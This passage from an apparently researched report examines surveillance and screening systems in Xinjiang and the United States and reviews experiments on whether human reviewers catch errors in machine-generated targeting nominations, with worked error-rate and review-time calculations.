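In Xinjiang, a "false positive" can therefore mean either that the software was wrong about a person or that it correctly detected lawful behaviour that the state treats as suspicious.

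A former police officer told Kang that surveillance cameras often misidentified people, as he found when he checked their identity cards. Leaked emails show Landasoft's engineers rushing to fix a software bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk. More accurate cameras and better-tested software would reduce such mistakes.

Checking for factual errors would not have helped Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital. In February 2018 the platform flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, which she had done, and she ended up in a camp.

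Suppose the platform flags 1,000 people for receiving calls from abroad, and 990 of them did receive such calls. Judged by the platform's rule, only 1% of the flags are wrong. But if one of the 1,000 is planning an attack, 99.9% of the flags fall on people who are not. A government could truthfully report the 1% figure as evidence of precision, since it measures how well the software follows the rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is a good way to find attackers.

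The Xinjiang platform also looked for people using phones, cars or identity cards registered to someone else. In Gaza, a borrowed phone could lead the army to bomb the wrong man, but in Xinjiang the mismatch itself was treated as a reason to investigate. A woman told Human Rights Watch that her mother bought a SIM card with her brother's identity card and used it to call her abroad. The authorities detained both the mother and the brother.

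A past detention could also lead to a new flag. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim said police released him after several weeks because he was innocent. A week later, an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station, where they advised him to stay away from public places. "They update the list every day," one told him. The alert was accurate only in that Alim was on the list.

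### Reviewing names under pressure

An officer reviewing Ms. T's case could confirm the number, dates and length of the calls, and learn that her sister lived abroad. Each check would support the flag. To clear her, the officer would have had to decide that a call from a sister was not a reason for detention, which officers had little freedom to do.

Six former officers and administrators told Kang that officials issued arrest quotas. One of the six was Sidik, a teacher whom the authorities put in charge of monitoring her building. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, said officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and that the platform's targets were "absolutely correct". The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. Officials who seemed disloyal, especially those from ethnic minorities, risked detention themselves.

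Qabylqai's boss at first thought her flag was a mistake, because he knew her to be a good person. Then he looked at the platform and saw her name. He had the independent knowledge of her that a reviewer needs, but the listing was enough to override it.

Because of quotas, officials also sent people to the camps without needing an algorithm to find them. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that his colleagues first arrested people who spread terrorist videos or sent money to a banned group. Once there were quotas, he said, they began arresting people at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. Even an accurate system would not prevent such arrests, because if it finds three people and an office has to deliver 100, officers will still look for the other 97.

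The same official said that in a later period, reviewers rarely marked anyone as suspicious. He and his colleagues had too many alerts to investigate properly, so they asked leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and when he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. This probably kept some innocent people out of the camps, but it was no more careful than the earlier arrests, and a dangerous person could have given the same answer.

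### The Chinese government's account

The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity". It denied any large-scale human rights violations and said that it respects privacy and legal rights, that it does not target any ethnicity, and that Western countries also use such technology. Chinese authorities have also described their systems as sophisticated tools for targeting criminals "with precision".

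The region had suffered serious violence, including riots in 2009 that killed hundreds and the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014. Some of the material that police searched for did call for violence. The claim about ethnicity also has some support, since Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviours the app flagged, such as heavy electricity use, were neutral as to ethnicity and religion. But Kang reports that administrators also deduct points for being Uyghur, and if so, the system as a whole is not neutral.

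The claim of precision is much weaker. In a 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. By the Party's figures, four prefectures sent more people than that to "education and training" in one week of June 2017. Even if that week's intake had included everyone arrested as a terrorist since 2014, about 2,700 of the people sent to the camps would not have been terrorists by the government's own count. The real number was probably much higher, because the arrests covered the whole region and about five years.

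### What is known about current use

Officials used the platform for more purposes after the mass detentions. Human Rights Watch found government reports from 2018 and 2019 showing that officials used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose "politically reliable" people for labour transfers to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC also built a system with the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, where many Hui Muslims live.

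There is less evidence from recent years. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), mass surveillance and arbitrary detention continue in Xinjiang. Some camps appear to have closed, but official figures suggest that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are still in prison. The authorities moved some people from the camps into the prison system, so people chosen for detention were not necessarily freed when a camp closed.

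*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, used government and company records to trace who supplies surveillance equipment to Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It drew on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to the Newsweek newsletter *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Such records do not depend on the memories of people who have fled, and they are good evidence that the authorities are still buying these systems. However, they cannot show how many people a system flags or how often officers reject a name.

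Former officials are most likely to know, but it has become harder for them to talk. According to Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), a secrecy regulation that took effect in Xinjiang on 1 March 2026 bars people who had access to classified information from travelling abroad or speaking publicly. The regulation also requires the authorities to use AI and big data to monitor the flow of information.

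## United States: social-media screening of visa holders and immigrants

In the United States, officials also search social-media posts, phone data and government databases for people to detain or expel. Most of these people are foreigners with visas or residence permits, and some have been able to sue. Records from their court cases show, often in officials' own words, where the names came from and how long anyone spent checking them.

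The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) does much of the searching, mainly through Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The State Department issues and revokes visas.

### What the early tests found

DHS began testing social-media screening after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, when 25 senators asked it to look for links to terrorism in the accounts of visitors and immigrants. The department's inspector general reviewed the first trials in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017).

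Before software can screen a person's posts, it has to find the right account. In a trial that began in April 2016, the agency that handles immigration benefits asked refugees to volunteer their user names, which it ran through a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The accounts the tool returned did not always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check the results by hand. The agency concluded that the tool was not viable and that people were better at finding accounts.

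The numbers are blacked out in the published report, but they might not have shown whether the tool was accurate enough to pass, because the agency had never decided what share of matches had to be right. ICE chose some measures for its own trial in August 2016 but had no plan for using them to judge whether the program worked. DHS accepted the inspector general's recommendation and pointed out that when it started, neither private companies nor the government could screen social media on a large scale. Today's language models analyze posts far better than the tools of 2016 did, but the account they analyze may still belong to someone else with the same name.

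Under its Extreme Vetting Initiative, ICE wanted software that would use social media and other online sources to predict who would contribute to the "national interest" and who might commit a terrorist act, according to the Brennan Center's *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm* (2018). In November 2017, more than 100 organisations and technology experts objected, as Human Rights Watch's *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug* (2018) reports. The experts said that no computational method could reliably assess such traits. Software would need confirmed examples to learn from, and nobody has a list of people proven to contribute to the national interest. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *DHS Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative* (2018), a letter to members of Congress, called the monitoring techniques unreliable and discriminatory.

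ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement in May 2018 and said it would emphasise human oversight instead, but it kept the monitoring plan. Sharma (2019) reports that DHS turned the plan into a $113 million contract for labour and awarded it to General Dynamics that August.

### Catch and Revoke

On 6 March 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the State Department was launching "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Unnamed senior officials said the effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts.

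A week earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had sent a cable with the same name to more than 200 diplomatic posts, telling consular officers to monitor visa holders through law-enforcement systems and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. A follow-up cable in May reported a 150% increase in revocations over the period from 1 March to 15 April 2024.

The cables became public through *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. The trial judge's decision, *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), also describes how officials found student protesters. According to the decision, most of the names came from a website, and analysts did the reading.

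Peter Hatch, who runs the intelligence office of ICE's investigations branch, said DHS leaders told him in March 2025 to review the more than 5,000 people listed on Canary Mission. NewsNation's *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian campus activists unlawful* describes the site as an anonymously run, pro-Israel blacklist. Hatch had not heard of it before that month. Other names came from senior officials and from the website of another group, Betar US.

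Hatch's analysts normally wrote a report on everyone they reviewed. This list was too long for that, even after he moved staff from counterterrorism, cybercrime and trade work, so they wrote reports only on people who had taken part in protests. Reports covered fewer than 5% of the names, or under 250 people. This does not show that the analysts investigated and cleared the rest, since a list of campus activists probably includes many American citizens, whom ICE cannot deport.

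The analysts looked for signs of support for terrorism, from statements praising a terrorist leader to donations. Nobody had given them a definition of support, and Hatch said they did not judge whether an activity amounted to support. Their reports went to Andre Watson, who headed the investigators' national security division. He signed letters, written by others, asking the State Department to decide. John Armstrong, the senior consular official there, recommended declaring three permanent residents, Yunseo Chung, Mahmoud Khalil and Mohsen Mahdawi, deportable. Young found that Armstrong relied solely on the papers from DHS. Rubio adopted each recommendation the same day.

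Armstrong's staff did look for independent information about a fourth person, the Georgetown University researcher Badar Khan Suri. They found none and deferred to DHS's assessment. The reviewers before the Minab strike had similarly relied on one another's assessments. Part of the case against Khan Suri was his marriage to the daughter of a senior Hamas figure.

The letters about Chung and Khalil cited a protest at which people handed out leaflets written by Hamas. There was no evidence that either had handed out any, yet the White House press secretary said Khalil had. In an interview with NPR, the deputy secretary of homeland security repeatedly described Khalil as a visa holder, even after the interviewer told him Khalil was a permanent resident.

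During the review, Armstrong warned Rubio that DHS had found no other grounds for deporting Chung, Khalil or Mahdawi, and that courts were likely to scrutinise the decisions. In the later cases, he also warned that a court might consider the conduct inseparable from protected speech. He recommended deportation anyway, and Rubio agreed.

On 30 September 2025, Young ruled that Rubio and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had set out to chill the speech of non-citizens. The government had denied at trial that any such policy existed, and its lawyer called it "a product of the imagination and creative conjuring of the plaintiffs", NewsNation reported. In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a case page by the Knight Institute, which filed the lawsuit. The appeals court suspended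 the part of his order that would have helped members of the two associations quickly challenge changes in their immigration status. By late November 2026 both sides had filed written arguments, but the court had not set a hearing date.

The ruling is about speech, so it gives no error rate. Young made no finding on whether Canary Mission's entries were true. The officials' description of their search also leaves it unclear whether the AI reviews that Axios reported took place. The State Department may have run them separately, or the officials who spoke to Axios may have been describing a plan.

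### 1.3 million student records

Watson and Armstrong also handled a much larger search that spring that did not involve social-media posts. ICE compared the records of foreign students in SEVIS, the government's student-tracking database, with the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a police database. Watson's staff called this the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. Watson said in court that it was not in writing anywhere.

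Most of the figures below come from Watson's answers in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). The number of terminations is an estimate by another government witness, given in a later ruling.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Student records compared with the police database | just under 1.3 million |
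| Initial hits | over 16,000 |
| Names sent to the State Department | over 6,400 |
| Valid visas revoked | over 3,000 |
| Student records terminated, January to early May 2025 | about 5,500 |
| False matches found in a later check | 23 |

About 60% of the initial hits dropped out before the list reached the State Department. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* says these were false matches. The staff seem to have been good at removing them, since the later check found only 23 more. If all 23 were among the 6,400 names, that is an error rate of about 0.4%.

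But this rate only measures whether ICE had linked the right student to the right police record. As in Xinjiang, a correct match could still be a bad reason to act. The police database includes people whom officers arrested but prosecutors never charged, and even missing persons. Akshar Patel, whose lawsuit led to the hearing, was in the database because of a speeding incident, and his record was marked "case dismissed". He had already disclosed the incident to the government at least twice.

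*Memorandum Opinion*, a 2026 ruling by Sooknanan, another federal judge in Washington, describes similar cases. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy was charged with shoplifting, but the charge was dismissed after she took a course and did community service, and her database entry recorded the dismissal. Another student had driven erratically because of undiagnosed bipolar disorder, and prosecutors dropped the case when they learned of the disorder. The immigration rules are much narrower than the search. Under those rules, a student fails to maintain status because of a crime if convicted of a violent offence that carries a possible sentence of more than a year.

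Students with dismissed charges may have been more willing to sue than those with serious convictions, so these cases don't show what share of the 6,400 had done nothing serious. Immigration lawyers told Michigan Public that many of the hits were for minor matters, including traffic offences (*Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*, 2025).

Watson said his staff reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. Between 10 and 20 employees, with help from contractors, spent two to three weeks on the search. If the employees had spent all of that time on the 16,000 hits, they would have had roughly three to nine minutes for each, enough to see that a case had been dismissed. But dismissals do not seem to have led anyone to take names off the list. The State Department sent every name back, and AIP says it is unclear whether the review at either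 department spared anyone. The gap between 6,400 names and 5,500 terminations could mean that it did, or it could come from different ways of counting.

The later stages were much faster. On 1 April 2025 Watson sent the State Department a batch of 735 names at 4:58 p.m. At 3:35 the next afternoon, the State Department asked DHS to terminate the records of students without a valid visa, and asked how to prioritise revoking the visas of the rest. A DHS official took fifteen minutes, or about 1.2 seconds per person, to answer that everyone's record should be terminated, which went further than the State Department had asked.

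ICE then recorded that the students had failed to maintain their status. The government's lawyer conceded that this was not the right description. He guessed that whoever made the entry had chosen it because no other menu option had space to mention the database hit. The government also argued that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along, and that a termination was only a "red flag" for schools and other agencies to follow up. Students would have had difficulty knowing that. Bushireddy's university told her that ICE had terminated her record for failing to maintain status, and Sooknanan writes that students in her position heard that they had to leave the country immediately. The judge in Patel's case, Ana Reyes, pointed out that ICE could have sent the universities a letter asking them to look into the hits.

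In 2024 the student-visa office had initiated only about six terminations. After students sued across the country, ICE restored records and issued a new policy on terminations in late April 2025. Sooknanan nevertheless ruled that the termination of Bushireddy's record had been arbitrary and capricious, after a similar ruling in Patel's case in February 2026. She was not reassured by the new policy, which lets ICE terminate a record when it has "evidence" of a violation but adds no safeguards on how ICE decides. Bushireddy's restored record also still shows the termination, and the State Department had not reinstated her visa.

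ICE has not resumed the mass terminations, according to AIP's *Developments following reactivations*. But the State Department has continued to revoke visas. It said in January 2026 that it had revoked 8,000 student visas during 2025, mostly after encounters with the police. It has not said whether these decisions still start from a simple database match.

### Finding people to arrest

ICE also uses tools to find people. In October 2025 Wired reported, citing contracting documents, that the agency planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media around the clock for leads. They were to complete the most urgent cases within 30 minutes. In that time, a researcher can find an account under the right name but may not have time to confirm that it belongs to the right person, which was the problem in the 2016 trial.

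Another source is phone-location data, which ordinary apps collect and brokers sell to customers including government agencies. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had bought such data without following the department's privacy rules. The technology site 404 Media reported in autumn 2025 that ICE was buying access to a tool covering hundreds of millions of phones. The records identify a device, and an analyst infers its owner from where it is kept overnight, so if six people share a house, the owner could be any of them.

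ELITE is a tool from Palantir, the company that supplies Maven. In January 2026, 404 Media reported from internal ICE material that ELITE shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Unlike Lavender's score, which concerned whether someone belonged to a group, this score concerns only where someone lives, so even a score of 100 would not indicate whether the person may legally be deported.

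As with Lavender's ratings, a score of 80 may not mean an 80% chance that the address is right. This would be fairly easy to check here, because officers find out whether an address is right when they go to it. ICE could publish how often the addresses are right.

People may then have to prove who they are because agents have the wrong address, or because they live near the right one. By October 2025, ProPublica had counted more than 170 US citizens whom immigration agents held during raids or protests. The count does not show how many of those stops began with a software lead, so it can't be used as an error rate for ELITE or any other tool.

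### The government's justification

Officials defend the screening mainly as a matter of who may be in the country. Rubio argued in March 2025 that because the government would refuse a visa to an applicant who said he supported Hamas and planned to disrupt universities, it should be able to revoke the visa of someone who did so after arriving. "This is not about free speech," he said, adding that no one has a right to a student visa or a green card.

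The law lets the secretary of state revoke visas at any time at his discretion, but it is more restrictive about deporting people for foreign-policy reasons. Lawful beliefs and statements are generally not sufficient grounds unless the secretary personally determines that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake. The government could identify only four uses of this power before 2025, none of them over speech in the United States.

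The other argument is that missing a dangerous person can lead to an attack. Armstrong told the court that if officials got such decisions wrong, "you get 9/11", and mentioned the Boston bombing and a recent firebomb attack in Colorado. That risk is a good reason to investigate leads even though some will prove false, but a weaker reason to act on a lead without investigating it. Moving counterterrorism analysts to work on a list of protesters may also have made it easier to miss an attacker.

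### Objections on accuracy

After the Axios report, pro-Palestinian organisations and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said that officials should not rely on AI to assess speech about such a complicated conflict, according to Dawn's *Rights advocates concerned by reported US plan to use AI* (2025). A student may post a Hamas statement to endorse it, to condemn it or because she is writing a thesis about it.

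People would have trouble with the same posts, because officials did not share a definition of what they were looking for. Armstrong said he had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism. He believes it includes prejudice against Israel, and that people who say they are only against Israel are using "a dodge". The State Department says on its website that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic. Reviewers using these two standards could classify the same post differently, and without an agreed standard no one can say which reviewer, or which program, made the mistake. An Israeli veteran described marking people as targets because of what they displayed on Facebook, which raises the same problem with much worse consequences.

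### Objections on free speech

The free-speech objection would remain even if the screening made no mistakes. If software identified every foreign student who had criticised Israel, and nobody else, its accuracy would make the students more afraid to speak. Knight Institute lawyer Xiangnong Wang said the First Amendment bars the government from using immigration law to punish people for their political views. In its appeal brief, AAUP (2026) argues that non-citizens keep their right to political speech even when the government is trying to deport them, and that immigration law does not prevent the courts from hearing the case.

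The trial witnesses included professors who had changed their behaviour after Khalil's arrest. Nadje Al-Ali, a permanent resident who teaches at Brown University, cancelled trips abroad, stopped going to protests, and gave up work on an article about Hamas and Israel.

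## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Human review was part of the official procedure in most of these cases, but the records rarely show how many wrong nominations it stopped. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often people correct a machine's mistakes and how often they accept them.

Reviewers can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. Both have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, its crews defaulted to the automated settings, and three people died. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in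 Judgment?*, give an example of algorithm aversion, the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested automation bias in a simulated drone mission. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

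The robot disagreed at random in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 people in the US |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
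| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell because most of the first answers were right, so most of the robot's objections were wrong. In the online experiment, when the robot objected, participants changed their minds about whether to fire about two-thirds of the time, and their final answers were less accurate than coin tosses.

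*Study* (2024), UC Merced's announcement, says that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Those figures cover only the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Across all rounds, accuracy fell by roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, which is closer to how targeting software usually looks. Participants' own uncertainty mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer despite an objection had rated their confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Participants were also less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's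 advice.

None of the participants took part as a trained operator, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures. They made it hard enough that people would feel unsure. The symbols had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants had unlimited time to answer but nothing to check, whereas an intelligence analyst can usually reopen a file or look for another source. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so some participants might have yielded to anyone who disagreed with them.

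The task was realistic in one respect, though, because participants never learned whether their answers were right, and officers who approve strikes often get no reliable feedback either. Without feedback, participants had no way to discover that the robot was unreliable, and in the online experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves.

### Nine countries and West Point

In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn compared AI with human advisers by surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

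Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was correct in a random half of the rounds, so it contradicted them about half the time. Even if every change followed a contradiction, participants gave way in at most about 46% of the rounds where the advice contradicted them, less often than in the drone task. They followed human analysts most often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. They were more likely to follow the AI when the adviser was still in training.

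Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people knew about AI. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a predicted 20% chance of changing an answer on its advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The differences are modest, and the result for the top of the scale depends on few people, since only 25 of 9,016 participants got both questions in the AI quiz fully right.

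Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI gave wrong advice in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. The paper also gives lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which include rounds in which the AI was right.

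The difference is large, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may have helped, though they did not test this. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before ChatGPT was released. The public sample came from nine countries, and the cadets all came from one American academy, where fewer than half of the 529 invited took part. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues see as a sign of well-judged trust. But the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the untested one, so following the label did not help cadets catch errors.

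The two groups apparently rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% of the easier rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly and then received the same answer from the AI seems to have counted as rejecting the advice. About half of the advice was correct by design, so 44.4% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

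### Israeli personnel and Australian simulations

The largest military experiment, by contrast, found no evidence of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes these results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

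More detailed information removed this difference. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations of the AI's output also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. A reader who summarised the paper on the same page wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

These results measure which source participants trusted more, not how often they would have caught a wrong nomination. Someone who approves 60% of an AI's proposals and 70% of an analyst's may still approve most of the false ones from both. Extra detail is also useful only if it helps people tell true nominations from false ones. Shereshevsky himself calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations.

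In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked participants in simulated battlefield scenes whether to shoot, with or without software that labels the people and objects on screen. In fairly simple situations, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels did not significantly improve or worsen their choices.

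### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because participants could see more of the evidence in some experiments than in others. In the drone task, the evidence had disappeared and people were unsure, so they often deferred to the machine. The software made little difference with the Australian scenes, where participants could still see the evidence. Participants in the aircraft task also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid a feature. Deciding whether a stranger in Gaza belongs to an armed group is closer to the drone task in this respect, because the analyst can't see membership in a photograph.

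The studies also measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people changed their minds after an objection, while the Israeli researchers compared approval of human and AI recommendations. Both results could be true of the same officer, who might prefer a colleague's report but still doubt his own judgement when a machine contradicts it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on people working with AI advice, warns that most of the experiments used novices and that their tasks may not be comparable.

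The Israeli study is the better guide to what soldiers think of targeting software when they can decide freely, but it is less useful for predicting what they do under orders to accept a list, as the Lavender officers described. An experiment on individuals would not detect a problem that Kahn and colleagues point out. If official procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, even if no individual reviewer is biased.

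Another gap is errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Such an error was the reported problem before the strike on Minab, when some staff expected Maven to flag old data.

### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose software flags 1,000 people, 100 of them in error. The effect of review depends on how many of those 100 the reviewer catches and how many of the other 900 the reviewer wrongly rejects.

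| Reviewer | False nominations caught | True nominations rejected | Total approved | False nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Catches half, wrongly rejects 5% | 50 | 45 | 905 | 50 (5.5%) |
| Catches nine in ten, wrongly rejects 5% | 90 | 45 | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
| Rejects 5% of both kinds | 5 | 45 | 950 | 95 (10%) |

In general, if *q* is the share of nominations that are false, *s* the share of false ones the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of true ones the reviewer wrongly rejects, then

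share of approved nominations that are false = *q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)].

The reviewer in the last row rejects 50 people, but the error rate stays at 10% because the rejections are unrelated to whether a person is a true member. This can happen when reviewers see only the record that caused the software's error, and they may then catch almost none of the errors.

A second reviewer helps only if that person can see different evidence. If the second reviewer catches half of the 50 remaining false nominations and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, the final list has 25 false names among about 837, or 3%. If both reviewers work from the same misleading record, the second may miss the same 50 as the first. The reviewers before the Minab strike similarly shared one false premise.

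Deferring to the machine can also be sensible. Suppose 900 of 1,000 nominations are true, and a reviewer working from the file judges 70% of both the true and the false ones correctly, about the accuracy of people's first answers in the drone task. The reviewer would doubt 70 false nominations and 270 true ones, so 79% of the doubts would be mistaken. A reviewer who only wanted to be right as often as possible should approve everything, which would be right 90% of the time.

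But killing a civilian and leaving a militant alive for now are very different mistakes. In this example, 21% of the 340 doubtful cases are false, about twice the share in the whole list. If the reviewer held them all back until someone found better evidence, the army would avoid acting on 70 of the 100 false nominations for now. It would also delay action on 270 true ones, which matters most if those people are about to attack.

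### How long review takes

Independent evidence takes time to find. The table applies three checking times to 37,000 nominations, Lavender's reported peak. The last column assumes that the army wants to finish in two weeks and that each reviewer works eight hours every day.

| Time per nomination | Total time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | 2 |
| 5 minutes | about 3,083 hours | 28 |
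| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 165 |

If two people each spent 30 minutes reviewing every name separately, the army would need about 330 reviewers. That is a lot of trained staff, but not impossible for an army at war. The reviewers would also need access to other sources and enough Arabic to read them.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a report in The Washington Post, think the early accounts of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept. Short checks and commanders' tolerance for error are compatible explanations, because a commander who has already accepted a 10% error rate has less reason to order longer checks.

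The experiments do not establish how much time reviewers need to catch a machine's errors. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants less time in the harder rounds but also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Participants in the drone task had unlimited time for their first answer and still deferred to random advice afterwards.

### What might improve review

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs make people question the machine's output and verify it independently. The research covers work with AI in general, so it does not show how many false targets an army would catch.

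Explanations of the machine's output are less certain to help. The Israeli experiment suggests that explanations make soldiers more willing to use the machine's recommendations and more thoughtful about them. But Kahn and colleagues report that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

It is easy to ask reviewers for a first judgement before they see the score. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that forced people to think more analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request, might also help in life-or-death decisions. However, their own participants answered first and still changed most of their answers when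 the robot disagreed. Some might have changed their answers even more often if they hadn't answered first, but the experiments had no comparison group that saw the robot's advice before answering.

If the software stores a reviewer's first judgement alongside the final decision, a supervisor can also find every case where the reviewer dropped an objection after seeing the score, and have someone else investigate a sample of them.

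None of the military experiments described here tested whether requiring reviewers to state their reasons reduces errors. A written reason could expose an approval based only on a high score. It could also become a formality, particularly if the reviewer picks it from a menu, as seems to have happened when ICE terminated students' records.

Planted test cases would directly measure how often reviewers catch errors. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices them. An army could add fake nominations to a reviewer's list and remove them before anyone could act on them. The fakes would have to resemble the system's real mistakes, such as a phone that now has a different user, because a reviewer could pass an easier test by rejecting every woman on the list.

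Some indirect evidence also supports planting false nominations among the real ones. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If reviewers know that some of today's nominations are false, they have a reason to keep looking. But a supervisor needs many planted cases to estimate how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches five out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

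Rejection rates are easier to record but hard to interpret alone. In the example above, the reviewer who catches half of the false nominations rejects 95 of 1,000 names, but a reviewer who rejected 95 names at random would have the same rate. A rate near zero is still a useful warning if an earlier audit found that 10% of nominations were wrong. The military experiments did not test whether publishing or monitoring these rates changes how carefully people review.

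The experiments did not test caps on volume either. Twenty reviewers who spend 30 minutes on each nomination can check 320 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 would take about 116 days. If the software sends them 1,000 in a day, most will have to wait or the checks will have to be shorter. A daily cap of 320 would make commanders choose which names are worth reviewing.

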